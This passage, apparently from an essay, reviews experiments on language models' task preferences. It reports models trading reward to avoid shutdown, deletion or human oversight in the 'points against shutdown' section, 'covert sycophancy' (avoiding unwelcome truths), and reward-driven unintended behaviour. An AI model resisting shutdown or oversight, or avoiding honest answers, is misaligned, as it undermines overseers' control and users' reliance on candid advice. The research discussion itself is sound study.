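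The gap between dull and creative jobs was wider in more capable models. It correlated with a standard index of capability at 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and at 0.58 among the nine that never did, though the second correlation could be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

In another experiment, researchers chose 180 questions of nine types from the question-and-answer site Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions of their own. To make these, they let the models write essays on any topic they chose. A language model then read some of the essays and invented questions that could have prompted them. An essay about fungi, for example, led to a question about what makes fungi so special.

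Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine types of real question, often by hundreds of points. Explaining a concept and solving a technical problem came next, while recommending products and making ethical judgements scored low with all 20 models.

"Leisure" is a misleading name if it suggests rest, since answering a question about fungi is as much work for a model as answering one about a broken printer. The more modest finding is that what models write when free to choose predicts which questions they pick. This finding still needs checking, because a language model wrote the leisure questions but none of the others in this set. The researchers told it to imitate the messy style of real users, but the models may still have favoured something in the wording of those questions.

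The essays were surprisingly alike. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models behaved less alike when they had free time with a computer terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

The researchers also had the models label a larger set of 514 questions for 15 features, and estimated how much each feature made the models more or less likely to choose a question. Models preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful (+204 points) and avoided those that were obscene (−463) or where an answer might do harm (−120). They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome (−310). Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over a harmless one of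 the same kind only about 14% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Earlier models flattered their users, and the researchers suggest that today's models may instead avoid saying anything when the truth would hurt. This is a concern for anyone who relies on a model for candid advice. However, the models in this experiment had to leave one of the two questions unanswered, and the prompt asked which they would *prefer* to answer. A model could prefer giving good news and still tell users the truth, as a doctor can with patients.

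The last set of choices used realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, retail and finance. The researchers stopped each reply after a few hundred words to save money, but did not tell the models this before they chose. Models agreed less about occupations than about types of question. The typical correlation between two models was 0.53 for occupations and 0.79 for types of question.

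More capable models also seemed to have more consistent preferences. An inconsistent model might choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. On the Quora questions, such cycles were rarer in more capable models (r = −0.67), and the correlation was only slightly weaker without the six models with the strongest position biases (r = −0.60). On the occupational tasks, leaving out the strongly biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from more capable models being less affected by the order of the options.

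### Letters and coins

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) made models give something up to get the task they preferred, which Wang had not done. They first asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI and creativity more. Each model then explored a simulated building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to answer. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model, respectively.

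Each model had ten sessions with free access to all the rooms. In ten more, it received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter its favourite room and 2 to enter the room of criticism. In the final ten, it earned 2 coins for entering its favourite room and 20 for entering the room of criticism. The table gives the average number of letters that the two newer models read per session.

| | Opus 4: favourite topics | Opus 4: criticism | Sonnet 4: favourite topics | Sonnet 4: criticism |
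|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Favourite room costs most | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Criticism pays most | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read more letters about its favourite topics in all three conditions, although the difference between 3.6 and 3.3 letters is very small. Sonnet 4 strongly preferred its favourite topics when access was free, but mostly abandoned that preference when criticism paid better. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference, as its favourite topics made up 26% of the letters it read, compared with 25% expected by chance. When criticism paid most, Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

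The researchers never explained what the coins were for, so it is hard to say how much giving them up should matter to a model. Opus 4 also sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. A model that collects useless coins may be following the common game convention that players should collect whatever the game hands out. The sessions with free access are therefore the clearest evidence. In those sessions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 made many choices in a row, and what they chose to read matched what they had earlier said they liked. The experiment did not test for the undermining effect, which appears in people after payment stops.

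The models' answers about themselves were less consistent. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the three models and a fourth a 42-item well-being questionnaire, with items on autonomy and purpose in life. Changes to the prompt that should have made no difference, such as asking for a flower symbol after every word, generally changed the scores.

### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs with a simpler game. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, and the prompt says that its goal is to get as many as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brings something that a model might want to avoid, at a level from 0 to 10. The five threats are shutdown, deletion, human oversight, less computing power and restricted abilities. A model that cares about both getting points and avoiding shutdown should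 choose 3 when the threat is small and something else when it is large. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brings free time. The researchers tested eight models on each version, giving 48 combinations, and asked every question 50 times at every level.

They then analysed the same 48 combinations in two ways, so the two sets of figures overlap. They first looked for a statistically reliable link between the level and the choice, and found one in 23 combinations. For these, they calculated a switching point, the level at which the model is equally likely to choose 3 or not. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deletion, the switching point was 4.5, so the model usually took the points when the stated chance of deletion was 40% and usually gave them up at 50%. The paper reports that 15 of the switching points fell between 0 and 10, though its results list 16. The others fell outside the game's range.

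The second analysis also considered how large and how regular the change was:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Large, smooth change as the level rises | 1 |
| Sharp change at some level, or a smaller smooth one | 4 |
| Reliable but "weak" or irregular change | 17 |
| No meaningful trade-off | 26 |

The first two rows contain the five combinations, out of 48, that Mikaelson and colleagues count as coherent. These five and the 17 in the third row account for 22 of the 23 statistically reliable links. The other, GPT-5's response to losing computing power, is in the last row because the effect was too small to matter.

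Five out of 48 is a strict count, because a model reached the top two rows only if its share of choices moved in one direction at every step. A model that chose option 3 in 20 of 50 trials at one level and 21 at the next could fail because of a single reply. The label "weak" is also misleading for many cases. GPT-4o went from always taking the points to never taking them as deletion became more likely, but the researchers put it in the third row because the change was irregular.

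The last row is also ambiguous. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices never varied, which might mean that it has no preference about being deleted. But the prompt told it to get as many points as possible, so the model might have been following that instruction.

The researchers also tested whether models avoided threats only because a model that is shut down cannot earn points later. If so, the desire to avoid shutdown would be instrumental, and it should weaken when models are told that this is the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-5's response to restricted abilities was no longer statistically reliable, which the researchers took as partial support for the instrumental explanation. But they ran only 10 trials per level in this version instead of 50, and the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, so the smaller sample may fully explain the loss of statistical reliability.

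The models read that they would lose computing power or get free time, but neither happened. In this respect the game is closer to a survey than to Wang's experiments, where a model that chose to alphabetise 160 words then had to do it.

### How much depends on the test

Developers have begun to run such tests and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported revealed preferences in its 2025 card for Claude 4 and its 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The tests measure how a model's choices depend on whether a task is helpful, harmless, difficult or urgent, and on how much agency it involves. They cover only Claude models, so they cannot show whether a preference is unique to Claude. Anthropic has also promised to interview its models before it retires them, and it lets some of them end abusive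 conversations.

These policies make it important to know whether two tests of the same preference would agree. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five formats to test eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and loss of memory. In the first, the model chose between two outcomes. In the next two, it played a points game like Mikaelson's, with the levels given either in numbers or in words. In the fourth, it said how much of one outcome it would trade for another, and in the fifth, it predicted its own choice. Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers or refusals, so the main analysis covers the other five.

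Hung then divided the variation in the scores according to its source:

| What the variation depends on | Share |
|---|---|
| The outcome, whatever the model and format | 17.9% |
| The outcome and the format, in the same way for all models | 29.7% |
| The outcome and the model, whatever the format | 2.7% |
| The outcome, the model and the format together | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats of the same question | 31.1% |

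The third and fourth rows cover all the differences between the models' preferences, and together they account for 21.3% of the variation. The fourth row, which covers the differences that change with the format, makes up 87.6% of that share, calculated before rounding. So if one test finds that GPT dislikes shutdown more than Gemini does, a test in another format may well find the opposite. The models also have tastes in common, which the first row captures, so the 87.6% applies only to the differences between models and not to their preference scores as a whole.

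Some of the 87.6% is noise. When Hung simulated models whose preferences did not depend on the format, the same calculation gave 28% on average. But none of the 200 simulations gave more than 44%, so the format made a large difference.

The rankings models gave when choosing between two outcomes had almost no relation to their rankings in the points game with numbers (r = 0.01). This may help explain why researchers disagree about whether models have coherent preferences. Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes and reported in 2025 that the models do have coherent preferences, but there were few signs of them in Mikaelson's game.

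The five formats gave consistent results for how each model regarded human oversight, with a reliability of 0.89 out of 1. The reliability was zero for deletion, loss of memory, reduced computing power and ending a distressing conversation.

These figures cannot be applied directly to Wang's results, because all five of Hung's formats asked about hypothetical outcomes. Hung planned a format in which models would make choices within a task, but did not carry it out. A model may respond consistently to a list of words to alphabetise even if it has no settled response to the idea of being deleted, which it has never experienced. Reliability was 0.62 for engaging work and 0.46 for repetitive work, well above the 0.31 for shutdown. Nobody has yet tested whether tedium aversion persists when the format changes, so the finding is so far limited to one kind of choice.

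### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

A desire should affect how hard someone tries as well as what they choose. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models how motivated they were, from 0 to 100, to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which were already old by 2026. They gave coding tasks high ratings and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low ones. When a model later had to choose between two tasks in a separate session, the one it consistently chose had a rating 12 points higher on average. (The researchers recorded the choice and stopped the model before it did the task.)

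The models also did better on tasks they had rated highly. Another language model judged the answers, and its scores for quality and effort correlated with the ratings at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. But many low ratings went to tasks that a model could not do or had been trained to refuse. It would do badly at these however motivated it was, so the correlation may partly reflect ability. The judging model may also have given some answers higher effort scores just because they were long and enthusiastic.

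To test cause and effect, Nahum and colleagues added a sentence or two before the task. Prompts that described the task as meaningless or futile reliably produced shorter and worse answers. Promises of money, encouragement and threats raised the models' ratings of their own motivation, but had mixed effects on their work. The futility result is weaker evidence of motivation than it seems, because the prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which comes close to instructing the model not to try.

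Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoided this problem by keeping the instructions the same and changing only what success would bring. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or funding different policies. They used these choices to work out a ranking for each model, and the ranking predicted 94% of its other choices. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of its ranking. Other language models compared entries written under these two conditions without knowing which was which.

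The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. The judges chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The models could do better, because urging them to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer rather than a skilled one also helped.

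The experiment resembles outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed a lever less for pellets they had come to dislike, but these models worked as hard for the outcomes they ranked lowest as for those they ranked highest.

The models did noticeably worse work when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, even though that sponsor was no more real than the others. This weakens the objection that the models did not believe in the sponsor. However, Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have been responding to signs of harm instead of weighing up the result. A better objection is that even the lowest-ranked outcomes included good things, such as saved lives, and a conscientious person might write equally well for either cause.

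The experiment offered models preferred outcomes rather than preferred tasks, so it is not direct evidence against Wang's results. Someone can love crosswords without working harder at her job when promised one. Still, a natural next step would be to promise a model a "leisure" question in return for a good translation, and then ask the question.

### Imitation, training or accident

If models do prefer some tasks to others, the preferences may come from imitating people. Human writing is full of complaints about repetitive work, and a model that learned from it might produce similar complaints. Some of the ratings in Nahum and colleagues' study fit this explanation well. The models gave high motivation ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they cannot do. Their ratings also correlated at 0.47 with people's judgements of how much a typical person would want to do each task.

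Imitation explains other results less well. When free to write whatever they like, the models produce contemplative essays 84% of the time, but people do not. The models may be imitating how people imagine a thoughtful machine would write, but that explanation could fit almost any essay.

Another possibility is that the preferences come from later training, when developers reward a model that has already learned to predict text for helpful and harmless answers. This easily explains why models prefer questions where they can help and avoid harmful and obscene ones. Wang and colleagues argue that it cannot explain many other preferences, because developers want models that will do tedious work and tell unwelcome truths. They therefore call these other preferences *emergent*, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them.

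That argument is too hasty, because training can reward behavior that developers didn't want. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Burda's curious agent to jump back and forth over a skull, but it did so because it was rewarded for new screens. Similarly, if the people who rate a model's answers give lower marks to unwelcome truths, the model will learn to avoid them, even if the developer didn't intend this. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest an origin of this kind for covert sycophancy. If training rewards a model for getting whole answers right, it may also learn to prefer short lists to long ones, because short lists have fewer chances for a mistake.

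The dislike of real estate is harder to explain in either way, so it is the best candidate for an unplanned preference. However, models from ten developers mostly shared this dislike, whereas a pure accident should affect different models differently. The models may have picked it up from one another, since developers often train models on text that other models wrote. They may also have been avoiding some other feature of the real estate tasks, which could have been longer, vaguer or more dependent on files that the models could not see.

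The best experiment would give the same choices to one model at several stages of its training. If the preferences come from imitation, they should already be present in the *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. If they come from training for helpfulness, they should appear when that training begins and grow as it continues. Researchers could identify accidents by repeating the later training several times from the same base model, changing only the random order of the examples. A preference that appeared in only some of the resulting models would be an accident of that order. Researchers could also change what the training rewards, for example by giving one copy extra reward for doing long, dull jobs well, to see whether its aversion to tedium disappeared.

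Testing base models would be difficult because they do not reliably follow instructions. Researchers would probably have to show a base model several examples of a choice followed by a completed task, and measure which option it was more likely to continue with. Most outsiders also lack access to the early versions of commercial models. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest going back to versions from before safety training.

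The closest thing so far is a pair of models in Hung's study, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which started from the same base model but received different later training. Their preferences had a correlation of only 0.05, while Llama's had correlations of about 0.6 with those of several unrelated models. This suggests that later training affects preferences more than the base model does. However, only 37% of Hermes's answers were usable, so the low correlation may instead be due to noise.

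### Quasi-desires and unstable models

Researchers can use Chalmers's idea of a quasi-desire to describe these results without first deciding whether models have minds. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls Davidson and Dennett's approach interpretationism. Chalmers uses the same test as they do, but he leaves open whether a system that passes it has real desires.

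By this test, many of Wang's models have a quasi-desire to avoid long, dull jobs, because assuming so helps predict their choices. The test doesn't depend on whether the preference came from imitation, training or accident, or on whether the model feels bored.

One objection is that models are too unstable to have even quasi-desires. The results on position and format make Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about rewording more concrete. If a model prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, an interpreter who concludes that it wants A will be wrong half the time.

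Chalmers's answer is like Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation creates a new agent. He attributes quasi-desires to the instance of the model in a particular conversation, not to the model itself. One instance can therefore argue for a new airport while another argues against it, without inconsistency.

This works well for goals that come from the conversation, like Isabella's party, and for Opus 4 in Tagliabue and Dung's building, where a single instance kept returning to the same room. But it does not help with Hung's results, because every question there began a new conversation. If each conversation has its own subject, then each subject made only one choice. Crediting it with a quasi-desire for what it chose explains nothing, because there is no other behaviour to predict.

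The answer also leaves out the most interesting result of Wang's experiments, which is that the choices formed a pattern even though each one also came from a separate conversation. Someone who knew the pattern could predict what the next instance would choose before its conversation began. It is therefore more natural to say that the model has a lasting disposition, which its instances share, and that each instance picks up more temporary goals from its prompt. People also have both, such as a lifelong dislike of paperwork and a brief desire for a sandwich.

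A greater problem is that too many dispositions count as quasi-desires. Supposing that Llama 3.3 70B wants whichever of two occupational tasks comes first predicts its choice more reliably than almost any claim about the kind of work it prefers. An interpreter could refuse to count this as a quasi-desire because a rational agent would have no reason to want whichever task comes first. But Quinn's radioman had no reason to want radios on either, and the judgement that his disposition is not a desire does not depend on any failure to predict what he will do.
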